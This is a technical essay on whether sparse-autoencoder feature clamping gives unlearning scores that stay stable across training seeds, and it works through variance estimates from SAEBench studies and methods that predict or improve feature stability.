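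Seeds can also affect how well a single feature detects a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) trained each SAE configuration with ten seeds and scored the best single feature by F1, which penalises both missed examples and false alarms. The score could vary substantially with the seed, although the overall trends stayed the same.

### A feature on the wrong side of a threshold

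The selection step also applies a cutoff, discarding any feature that fires too often on the retain set. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose two SAEs trained from different seeds each contain a feature for infection, with nearly identical decoder vectors. The feature fires on 0.8% of retain tokens in SAE A and on 1.2% in SAE B, where its encoder is slightly more sensitive. If the procedure drops features that fire on more than 1% of retain tokens, it keeps the infection feature in A but replaces it in B with the next feature on the list, which fires on laboratory mice.

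The experimenter clamps ten features in each SAE and asks the model 100 biology questions that it answered correctly before the clamping. With SAE A, the model gets 40 wrong, 15 of them only because of the infection feature. With SAE B, it still gets those 15 right but gets 3 others wrong because of the mouse feature, so it gets 40 − 15 + 3 = 28 wrong. The unlearning scores are 0.40 and 0.28, although the other nine features are the same and the tenth has a near-perfect match.

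A sweep over several settings can reduce this gap. Karvonen and colleagues also try a retain limit of 0.1%, which would exclude the infection feature from both SAEs. If that setting gave a score of 0.30 with both SAEs, the reported scores would be 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B. The gap could also vanish, because the infection feature fires on thousands of ordinary tokens. If clamping it made the model lose three of 300 MMLU answers, A's best setting would break the benchmark's limit on side effects and A would also score 0.30.

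How often this happens depends on how many useful features lie near a limit. In GPT-2, the average firing rate is 0.18% for unstable features and 0.44% for stable ones, both between the two SAEBench limits. Those rates come from a different model and different text, but they suggest that the limits fall in a range where features are common.

### One feature in one SAE, three in another

Threshold effects are worse when different seeds split a subject into features differently. In Li's experiment, only 20% of decoder vectors had a good enough match in a single vector from another seed. The rest needed a combination of vectors or had no close match. Allowing combinations recovered 57% of the full attribution graph, compared with 22% when each vector could have only one partner.

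Suppose SAE A has one feature for viruses, while SAE B divides the same tokens among three features that never fire together. Suppose also that a feature in either SAE must fire on at least 1.2% of forget tokens to make the top ten.

| SAE | Feature | Forget tokens | Retain tokens | Clamped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | viruses | 3.0% | 0.8% | yes |
| B | viral genetics | 1.4% | 0.2% | yes |
| B | transmission | 1.0% | 0.4% | no |
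| B | vaccines | 0.6% | 0.2% | no |

With A, the edit reaches every token on which the virus feature fires, while with B it reaches fewer than half of those tokens. Both SAEs contain the same information about viruses, but A ranks higher because it keeps that information in one feature.

Splitting can also help. If A's virus feature fired on 1.3% of retain tokens, it would exceed the 1% limit, whereas three smaller features that fired on 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.4% would all pass. Splitting alone therefore doesn't tell us which seed will score higher. But clamping 20 features instead of 10 would probably bring the two SAEs' results in the table closer together, since B's other two virus features would have a better chance of making the list.

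### Whether more features average out the differences

The last example suggests that clamping more features could let their differences cancel. On gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues found that clamping 20 or 50 features did more damage than clamping ten, as measured by loss on web text, but accuracy on MMLU showed no clear advantage for any of the three. All the features came from one SAE, so the experiment can't show whether clamping more of them would bring results from different seeds closer together.

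Another observation suggests how the damage builds up. When Farrell and colleagues selected features for gemma-2b-it by their estimated contribution to the answers, 3–5% of the features often added a huge amount of loss for almost no gain in unlearning. If 4% of candidates are like this and each selection is independent, the chance of including at least one is

P = 1 − 0.96ᴺ

which is 34% for ten features, 56% for 20 and 87% for 50. With ten or 20 features, some seeds would produce a list with a harmful feature and others would not. With 50, nearly all would, so the seeds would agree more but mostly on a bad result. Experimenters can screen out such features, as Farrell and colleagues did, but the basic selection procedure doesn't include this step.

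There are also often few features to average over on a given token. The original procedure clamps each feature only where it fires, so on many tokens it may clamp just one or two of the ten. Averaging is more plausible for the method of Muhamed and colleagues, which clamps all 20 features on every token of a passage that it classes as dangerous. The edit is then roughly the sum of 20 decoder vectors multiplied by −c.

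Suppose two seeds select N features each and have none in common, but all the selected decoder vectors lean slightly towards a shared biology direction. Let q be the average cosine similarity between two selected features, and suppose that they are otherwise unrelated. The cosine similarity between the two total edits is then about

Nq / (Nq + 1 − q)

| Average similarity q | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
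|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Clamping 50 biology features gives similar edits with both seeds if the features resemble one another even a little (q = 0.09), but quite different edits if they are almost perpendicular (q = 0.01). Anyone can check this by estimating q from the decoder vectors of a released SAE. Similar edits could still produce different scores, because the model may respond strongly to the part that differs.

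The third premise is therefore plausible for the original procedure and doubtful for methods that clamp a large group of features together. Neither judgment is based on a comparison between seeds.

### Picking the best of many settings

Unlearning papers usually report the best result from a sweep of settings, which complicates any comparison between seeds. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best of the ten scores will then exceed the true value by 1.54σ on average. Under the same assumptions, the average excess is 1.77σ for the 16 settings in SAEBench and about 2.6σ for the 150 combinations that Muhamed and colleagues list for the original procedure.

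Real settings are correlated, because they share an SAE and a set of questions. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess for ten settings falls to

1.54 σ √(1 − ρ)

If an edit truly removes 40% of the knowledge and is tested on 522 questions, the choice of questions gives its score a standard deviation of about 0.021. Reporting the best score from ten equally good settings with independent errors would raise the average reported score from 0.40 to 0.433. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would be about 0.415. The inflation is even smaller if one setting is clearly the best.

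Luck with the questions is thus a minor problem, but a sweep also tunes the settings to one SAE. A clamp strength that suits that SAE's features may be too weak or too damaging for another's. Copying the published settings to a retrained SAE will therefore probably give a lower score, even if the new SAE is just as good.

Repeating the sweep for every seed removes that disadvantage, but it also hides some of the variation. If ten settings respond independently to a change of seed, the standard deviation of the best score is only 0.59 times that of any single setting. The best-of-sweep score is therefore higher, and varies less across seeds, than the score a user would get with settings fixed in advance. In their repeated runs, Zehavi and colleagues made a reasonable compromise by fixing most settings beforehand and repeating the search for one of them in each run.

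Choosing the best seed inflates results in the same way. The main figures for synthetic data in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* show the best of ten seeds, which suits the paper's purpose of showing that good solutions exist. The appendix gives the standard deviation and the mean, which is what an experimenter who trains one SAE should expect.

### Different features, same knowledge removed

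The best reason to doubt this argument is that two sets of features can span the same subspace of activation space, so that an edit based on either removes the same knowledge. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy similar subspaces across seeds and have little effect individually. If the model's knowledge of virology lies in such a subspace, how each SAE divides that subspace into features may not matter to the unlearning score.

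Some methods are designed to depend only on the subspace that the selected features span. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) selects the features most active on the forget set and replaces their decoder vectors with a matrix Q of perpendicular vectors that span the same subspace. It then fine-tunes the language model, allowing the weights to change only within that subspace. The projection onto the subspace, QQᵀ, is the same for every such choice of Q. The features selected under two seeds could therefore be entirely different and still restrict the weights in the same way, provided they span the same subspace.

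However, this works only if the subspaces match closely, and the evidence for shared subspaces comes from much larger groups of features. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over roughly 500 dimensions. Ten of them span at most ten dimensions, and two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 500-dimensional space each capture, on average, only 2% of the squared length of vectors in the other. Biology features are not a random sample, so their subspaces should overlap more, but we can't infer how much more from the shared 500-dimensional region.

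*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides a better argument that results can be more stable than features. Some of its SAEs could adjust their decoder vectors during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Suppose two such SAEs, trained with different seeds, both pull a feature as far as allowed towards the same target f:

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

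d′ = 0.8 r′ + 0.6 f

The random starting vectors r and r′ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to f, so the similarity between d and d′ is only about 0.36. By the usual threshold of 0.7, such SAEs would share almost no features across seeds. Yet these SAEs matched or exceeded ordinary SAEs on RAVEL, scoring up to 0.78.

A low rate of matching features across seeds is not enough to predict unreliable edits. The concern that unlearning results depend on the seed is most credible when the method clamps a few features chosen by strict cut-offs, and less so when it edits a whole subspace or uses many features together as a detector. Ghosh and colleagues found unlearning to be the most sensitive of eight SAE evaluations to the SAE's configuration, which suggests that the robustness seen on RAVEL may not extend to unlearning.

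## How much unlearning scores have been seen to vary

No published study appears to have trained several SAEs that differ only in their seed and then run an unlearning test on each. The spread of unlearning scores across training seeds is therefore unknown. Researchers have instead measured how much unlearning scores change when something other than the SAE's seed is changed, and how much other SAE scores vary across seeds.

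### Repeated runs with the SAE seed held fixed

Zehavi and colleagues came closest, with five runs that varied the fine-tuned language model and the retain sample but not the SAE's seed. SCALPEL still outperformed the standard SAE on average across these runs, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on one particular fine-tuned model. The error bars are slightly too narrow even for the variation they cover, because they use the population standard deviation, which for five runs is about 11% smaller than the sample standard deviation.

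Studies of unlearning without SAEs show that results can vary widely with the seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on TOFU with five seeds and applied several unlearning methods to each copy. For some methods, including gradient ascent (training the model to do worse on the forget set), the results for individual seeds covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes.

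Forget quality, one of the two measures, is the p-value from a test of whether the model answers like one that never saw the forget set. It would vary a good deal by chance even among models that had all unlearned perfectly. Model utility, the other measure, combines scores on what the model should keep. It also varied widely, but it isn't a p-value, so the same explanation doesn't apply.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found far more stable results. Adding an extra loss term to an existing fine-tuning method raised its unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003 over three training seeds. The study also tested how quickly the knowledge came back when the unlearned models were fine-tuned on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples. The extra term reduced this recovery by 0.101, but the standard deviation over the same seeds was 0.032, about ten times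 as large as for the unlearning score.

A low spread for one unlearning method is therefore poor evidence about another, and neither study used an SAE.

### The error from the questions alone

One source of uncertainty can be calculated without repeating any experiment. Suppose an edited model would answer a fraction *a* of a very large pool of questions correctly, and an experimenter tests it on *n* of them chosen at random. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

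SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

Farrell and colleagues tested gemma-2b-it on 172 filtered biology questions. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 172), or about 0.023. Muhamed and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on 522 questions, so the standard error at the same accuracy is smaller.

| Accuracy after the edit | Standard error, 172 questions | Standard error, 522 questions |
|---|---|---|
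| 90% | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 70% | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.022 |

A measured accuracy of 90% on 172 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 85% to 94%. This range assumes the questions are independent. If several test the same fact, an edit will tend to change their answers together, and the real uncertainty will be larger.

Karvonen and colleagues limit side effects by allowing at most two wrong answers on 300 MMLU questions, so the choice of questions also affects which edits pass. An edit that would make the model get 1% of a very large pool of questions wrong has a 42% chance of passing, compared with 81% for an error rate of 0.5% and 6% for a rate of 2%. A different sample of questions could therefore admit or exclude the most effective edit, which would change the score even though the SAE had not changed.

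All of this concerns one edited model facing new questions. Seed variance concerns new SAEs, and it would remain even if the test had infinitely many questions. Suppose that the true accuracy varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, around an average of 90%. With 172 questions, the combined standard deviation is

√(0.04² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.046

Ten times as many questions would lower this only to 0.041. A longer test is useful for measuring how well one particular edit worked, but it does little to show what another SAE would achieve.

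When two SAEs are tested on the same questions, part of the error from the choice of questions cancels, because a question that both edited models get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between their scores. The standard errors in the table are therefore conservative for comparing two SAEs.

### Four amounts of training data

Ghosh and colleagues have published the largest set of unlearning scores for otherwise similar SAEs. They trained four types of SAE on activations from three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations, and scored them with SAEBench. SAEBench's unlearning test supports only Gemma models, so the unlearning scores all come from SAEs trained at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They did one training run for each combination of settings and data budget.

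The table shows six of their configurations with randomly sampled activations. A higher unlearning score means the edit removed more biology knowledge. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A value of 1 means no loss of performance.

| SAE type and width | L0 | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
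| ReLU, 65,536 | 101–107 | 0.154 | 0.169 | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0.969–0.979 |
| ReLU, 65,536 | 181–220 | 0.135 | 0.184 | 0.206 | 0.188 | 0.979–0.987 |
| JumpReLU, 65,536 | about 167 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.099 | 0.308 | 0.985–0.992 |
| JumpReLU, 65,536 | about 83 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.133 | 0.977–0.990 |
| BatchTopK, 16,384 | about 80 | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.979–0.987 |
| Matryoshka, 65,536 | about 160 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.984–0.992 |

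In the first row, the unlearning score falls to about a fifth when the training data increase from 50 to 500 million activations. In the third row, the same increase triples the score. Reconstruction hardly changes in either case. The JumpReLU SAEs trained on 50 and 500 million activations both have a loss recovered of 0.992, even though one removes three times as much biology knowledge as the other.

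The first row contains a gap of 0.139 and the third a gap of 0.265, which are too large for the choice of questions to explain. The published scores are multiples of about 0.0019, which implies a test with roughly 530 questions. The standard error of a difference between two scores would then be about 0.02, even if each score came from a different set of questions.

Not every configuration varied this much. The second row differs from the first only in its sparsity penalty, and its scores are fairly steady. The smaller ReLU SAEs, with 16,384 features, never scored above 0.045 with random sampling at any budget. But we can't learn much about stability from these low scores, because scores can't vary much when an SAE removes almost nothing.

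The table supports their description of unlearning as the most configuration-sensitive SAEBench test, but it's less clear what the scores are sensitive to.

### What the paired test can detect

To check whether more data helped, they used a paired t-test to compare the unlearning score of each 500-million SAE with that of the SAE of the same type, width and sparsity trained on less data. The table gives the average difference, which is positive where the 500-million SAEs did better.

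| SAE type | Compared with 5M | Compared with 25M | Compared with 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (12 pairs) | +0.009 (p = 0.60) | +0.002 (p = 0.90) | −0.008 (p = 0.42) |
| BatchTopK (4 pairs) | +0.060 (p = 0.08) | +0.044 (p = 0.24) | +0.047 (p = 0.005) |

Only one of the six differences is statistically significant. It may well be real, although it is based on just four pairs of SAEs. All four BatchTopK SAEs scored higher with 500 million activations than with 50 million, by 0.039 to 0.066. If data volume made no difference, at least one of six independent tests would produce a p-value this low about 3% of the time.

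The average changes for the ReLU SAEs are close to zero, but some individual scores moved much more. Between 5 and 500 million activations, one wide ReLU SAE gained 0.126 and another lost 0.124, while the average change over all 12 pairs was only 0.009. A paired t-test checks whether scores move in a consistent direction, so large movements in opposite directions cancel out. "No significant difference" here means that more data didn't reliably help, and the individual scores could still be very unstable.

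If data volume had no effect on any ReLU SAE, these differences would be due to chance alone. If the errors in the two scores of each pair were also independent, the standard deviation of a single score would be between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on which budget is compared with the reference. For the three ReLU SAEs that ever scored above 0.05, it would be between 0.04 and 0.08. Chance may not explain everything, so these figures aren't estimates of seed variance, but they suggest that it would be unwise to assume a spread of 0.01.

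Another of their experiments holds the amount of data fixed and varies which activations the SAE is trained on. It compares random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. With 5 million activations, one wide ReLU SAE scored 0.041 under random sampling and 0.225 under farthest-point sampling. With 50 million, a wide JumpReLU SAE scored 0.084 and 0.221, respectively. But the average difference between the sampling methods was not significant in any of the six comparisons.

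However, farthest-point sampling also changes the distribution of the data. In the 5-million sample, it raised the average length of the activation vectors by 29%, and the resulting SAEs usually had a lower L0. Some of the large gaps may therefore be real effects of the sampling method that differ between configurations.

### Why this is not a measure of seed variance

These experiments included only one training run per data budget, so they cannot separate the effect of data volume from chance. An SAE trained on 500 million activations may have learned better features for biology because of the amount of data or because of a lucky training run.

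The number of optimisation steps may also differ. Ghosh and colleagues write that the SAE uses each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048, so 5 million activations would allow about 2,400 steps and 500 million about 244,000. But they also write that they kept the number of steps fixed, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The starting weights probably did not change. The paper gives three example pairs of matched features, each with one feature from the 5-million SAE and one from the 500-million SAE. In two of the pairs, the feature has the same number in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). Feature numbering is arbitrary, so if the SAEs had started from different weights, the chance of the numbers matching would be less than one in 16,000 for each pair. Much more likely, both SAEs started from the same weights and these features kept their original numbers.

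If so, the large score differences arose without any change in starting weights, the source of randomness that Paulo and Belrose had isolated. Changing those weights might add further variation. It is still unclear whether the observed differences overstate or understate the variation across seeds, because the change in data volume could account for most of them.

If the SAEs shared starting weights, the paper's matching results might also overstate how well SAEs with different starting weights agree. On Gemma, 2.2%, 16.9% and 28.9% of BatchTopK features strictly matched the 500-million reference at the three smaller budgets, compared with 28.4%, 41.1% and 47.3% of ReLU features. More data would not necessarily improve agreement between SAEs with different starting weights, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability across seeds persists with longer training.

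A looser criterion, that the encoder and decoder matchings give a feature the same partner, produces much higher figures. Even at 5 million activations, 66.6% of BatchTopK features met it. But features matched this way can respond to unrelated subjects. One feature of a 5-million ReLU SAE responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, diseases and research, while its partner in the 500-million SAE responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. Using this match to transfer an unlearning edit from one SAE to the other would clamp a feature for the wrong subject.

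Matching also does not predict the unlearning scores. The share of features that matched the reference rose steadily with more data for both types of SAE, but the unlearning scores of the narrow BatchTopK SAE rose, fell and rose again. ReLU features matched the reference more often than BatchTopK features did, but a ReLU SAE had the largest drop in the table of scores. A high share of matched features across a whole dictionary therefore does not guarantee a stable unlearning score, at least when the amount of data also changes.

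### Scoring the same SAE five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) separates some of these sources of variation for other SAEBench tests. In the first experiment, Chanin ran each test with five evaluation seeds on a single Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Because the SAE never changed, all the spread comes from the scoring.

The tests fall into two groups, and those in the first only read the SAE's features. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from a few features. A larger version called sae-probes does this on 113 datasets instead of five. The automated interpretability test checks how accurately a written description of a feature predicts when that feature fires.

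The other tests, including RAVEL, intervene on features, as unlearning does. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong attribute, such as gender instead of profession, then zeroes the features linked to that attribute and measures how much the bias falls. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the features most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms that class's classifier more than the others.

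| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Relative to mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, leaving other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
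| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one evaluation each, before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the standard deviation of one score is s, that of a difference between two is s√2. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the calculation uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

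Δ* = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Averaging over several evaluation seeds lowers this threshold. Chanin gives about 1.6 s for three seeds and 1.0 s for five, but the formula in the same appendix gives 2.27 s and 1.46 s. The noise also differs between SAEs by up to about a factor of two, so the thresholds are rules of thumb for any SAE other than the one Chanin tested. They also don't cover variation from retraining.

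SCR and TPP are the tests most like unlearning, since both suppress a group of features chosen for a concept, and they are among the noisiest in the table. We can't assume that unlearning scores are equally noisy, because SCR and TPP train classifiers as part of the scoring, which adds randomness, while the unlearning test relies on multiple-choice answers. For an unlearning score of 0.15, a difference of 0.03 would be reliable if the relative noise were 5%, but if it were 23%, the difference would have to be about 0.14.

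### Twelve training runs

Because Chanin also trained SAEs with different seeds, this is the most informative published experiment on how the training seed affects SAEBench scores. It compares four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differ only in how many inner dictionaries the training procedure samples at each step (one to four). Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, on 300 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and scored all 12 SAEs at nine points during training.

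This design splits the variance of each score into three parts, for the variant, the training seed and the point in training. The share that belongs to the variant is

share_variant = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_snapshot)

where V_variant is the variance between the averages of the four variants, V_seed is the variance between seeds of the same variant, and V_snapshot is the variance within a single training run.

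| Score | Variant | Training seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, leaving other facts alone | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SCR, 20 features | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

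In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. In the real experiment, only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four of these measure reconstruction or a basic property of the dictionary, two come from sae-probes, and one comes from RAVEL. For the other 27, the experiment could not reliably distinguish the effect of the variant from chance.

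The seed column is the closest thing to direct evidence for the concern about unlearning. Changing the training seed had practically no effect on reconstruction error, but it accounted for 45% to 68% of the variance in the two SCR scores shown. Noise between snapshots alone would give the seed a share of only about 10%. So SAEs that differ only in their seed can be equally good at reconstruction, but suppressing their features can have noticeably different effects.

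But the seed's share for TPP was only 0.13, even though TPP also suppresses features, so unlearning could behave like either test. The shares are also relative and don't measure how many points a score would move, since 68% of a small variance may be a small amount. The individual values are imprecise too, because each variant had three seeds.

For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR with ten features, a different variant scored best under each of the three seeds. With only one SAE trained per variant, the winner on these scores would have depended on the seed. The count is not strong evidence of instability, because completely random winners would produce a three-way disagreement with probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin accordingly treats the count as an illustration of how weak the differences between variants are.

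These four variants are very similar, which makes them hard to compare. Chanin also trained four SAEs that differ more, covering two types (BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and two levels of sparsity. The rankings from different scores were much more consistent for these SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants. Each of these SAEs had only one training seed, but the result fits the common-sense view that chance is most likely to mislead researchers when they compare small changes to the same design.

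### Scores that are repeatable but wrong

A score that barely changes between seeds could still measure the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and measured how well each SAE recovered them. Sparse probing scores generally agreed with these measurements, while TPP scores with ten features had almost no correlation with them. SCR with ten features had a correlation of 0.65, but it scored 11 of the 35 SAEs above an ideal SAE made from the true features. With 500 features, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

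On Gemma, the TPP and SCR scores with 500 features also fell as training progressed, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either test. Some of the variation in these scores across seeds may therefore have little to do with SAE quality. This is another reason not to treat the seed shares for SCR as a forecast for unlearning.

Chanin shuffled the decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each feature still fired on the same texts but pushed in another feature's direction. The sparse probing score stayed at about 0.86, but SCR fell from 0.208 to roughly zero, and the RAVEL score for leaving other facts alone fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Sparse probing therefore can't detect a decoder change that ruins an intervention, so two seeds with the same probing score may still have different unlearning scores.

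### The test that the audit left out

Chanin left the unlearning test out of the audit, explaining that the test needs a chat model, while the other SAEBench tests, and most work on training SAEs, use base models. The omission is not a judgement about whether unlearning scores are reliable.

Nobody knows how much the unlearning score of a fixed SAE would change with new selection texts, how much of the variation between SAEs comes from the training seed, or whether SAEs with higher unlearning scores better recover the model's true features. The finding that only seven of 34 scores could separate similar variants is not evidence about unlearning either way.

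Chanin has published the 12 SAEs, so a first measurement would require no new training. At the speed Karvonen and colleagues report, running the unlearning test once on the final version of each would take about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card. But a small spread in scores would be only weak evidence of stability, because Chanin's SAEs may remove too little knowledge to differ much. The Matryoshka SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 500 million activations from the same layer scored only between 0.011 and 0.062. SAEs from the earlier layers, where unlearning works better, would give a more demanding test, but someone would have to train them first.

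## Predicting and improving the reproducibility of features

Training many SAEs and keeping only the features they share would find reproducible targets for unlearning, but it would take a lot of compute. It would take less to predict from a single SAE which features another seed would also produce, or to change the training so that more features reappear. Researchers have tried both, but none of the papers discussed here reports an unlearning score among its main results, so the case for using these methods in unlearning is indirect.

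### Predicting stability from one SAE

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether six statistics of a single SAE can predict which of its features are stable. The main experiments used TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. With three seeds, a feature counted as stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. The study excluded features with a match in only one. A logistic regression then used the six statistics to estimate each feature's probability of being stable.

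The study evaluated these scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE | 0.816 |
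| Reconstruction contribution | how much the reconstruction error rises, on tokens where the feature fires, if it is set to zero | 0.802 |
| Mean activation | how strongly the feature fires when it does | 0.780 |
| Encoder norm | length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Firing frequency | share of tokens on which the feature fires | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | constant that makes the feature fire more or less easily | 0.545 |
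| All six together | | 0.869 |

The statistics overlap a good deal. Without crowding, the other five still reach 0.837, and firing frequency adds nothing once the rest are present. The study suggests that crowded regions hold concepts that every SAE has to represent, while isolated features more often arise by chance from the starting weights. It also checked that crowding doesn't just make chance matches more likely by comparing an SAE with a randomly rotated copy of its partner. No feature had a match above 0.7, and crowding predicted the closest pairs no better than guessing.

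Sparsity and training length both strongly affected stability. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256 active, 69% of features were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. With 64 active, the stable share of the features that the study could classify rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

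The classifier also worked on SAEs it had not seen. On larger Pythia models, it scored within 0.012 of classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's typical values, compared with 0.823 for GPT-2's own classifier. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on an early checkpoint (50 million tokens) also did poorly on the final SAE, scoring 0.697.

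### Choosing features by predicted stability

An experimenter could use such a classifier to filter candidate features for clamping. Suppose there are 20 candidates, 12 stable and 8 unstable, and the classifier's scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.869, a cutoff midway between the groups would classify about 79% of each correctly. The filter would keep nine or ten stable features and about two unstable ones, reducing the unstable share from 40% to about 15%.

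That would be a useful improvement from training only one SAE, but the gain would probably be smaller in practice, because real candidates include the in-between features that the study left out. Someone still has to train several SAEs at least once to provide the labels. The study tested only TopK SAEs, whereas most unlearning experiments have used the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope.

Selecting crowded features could also have a drawback for unlearning. Clamping a feature to −100 moves the activation by about −40 along any neighbouring decoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.4. This may help if the neighbours of a virology feature concern other dangerous pathogens, but if they concern ordinary medicine, the most reproducible features could have the worst side effects.

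### Penalising large weights

Among the proposed changes to training, the simplest is the one that Jedryszek and Crook tested. They add the sum of the squared weights to the loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

The decoder vectors have a fixed length of one, so in practice the penalty only shrinks the encoder. A feature that contributes little to reconstruction then loses its encoder weights and dies.

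In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that passed the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per token, it reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features rose from at most 330 to roughly 600, so much of the percentage increase came from removing features that didn't reappear. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

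Their SAEs also had unusually few reproducible features to begin with. Even with the penalty, only about half of the features had a decoder match above 0.7. In the neighbour-crowding study, 64% of features had a match in both other SAEs without the penalty, on the same layer of the same model. Those SAEs had half as many features and an extra loss term to revive dead ones. Better training without the penalty might therefore improve reproducibility as much as the penalty did, without losing 90% of the dictionary.

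The penalty did improve steering, the closest thing to clamping that Jedryszek and Crook tried. They added a feature's decoder vector to the activations while the model generated text, and had GPT-5.1 judge whether this changed how the text related to the concept in the feature's label. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but these rates include only features with a valid label. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, compared with 185 of 300 with it. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

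The main risk for unlearning is that an SAE with 1,699 features may have none for a narrow subject such as viral genetics, which would leave no reproducible feature to clamp.

### Combining several SAEs

Another approach is to accept that SAEs differ across seeds and combine several of them. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) tried two ways of doing this. "Naive bagging" trains SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions, which amounts to using one large dictionary containing every feature of every SAE. Boosting trains the SAEs one after another, each on the error left by the previous ones.

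With eight SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average similarity between a feature and its closest match in another run was 0.633 for bagging and 0.583 for boosting, compared with 0.268 for a single SAE with as many features as the ensemble. Bagging gives each feature more SAEs in which it could have a match, but doesn't make any feature more reproducible. A feature that reappears in a quarter of SAEs has a match in at least one of eight with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%.

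This redundancy can cause attempts at removal to fail. Gadgil and colleagues ran SCR, the test of removing a classifier's gender bias, on Pythia-70M and zeroed 20 features. A higher score means they removed more of the bias.

| Professions | Single large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
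| Attorney, teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

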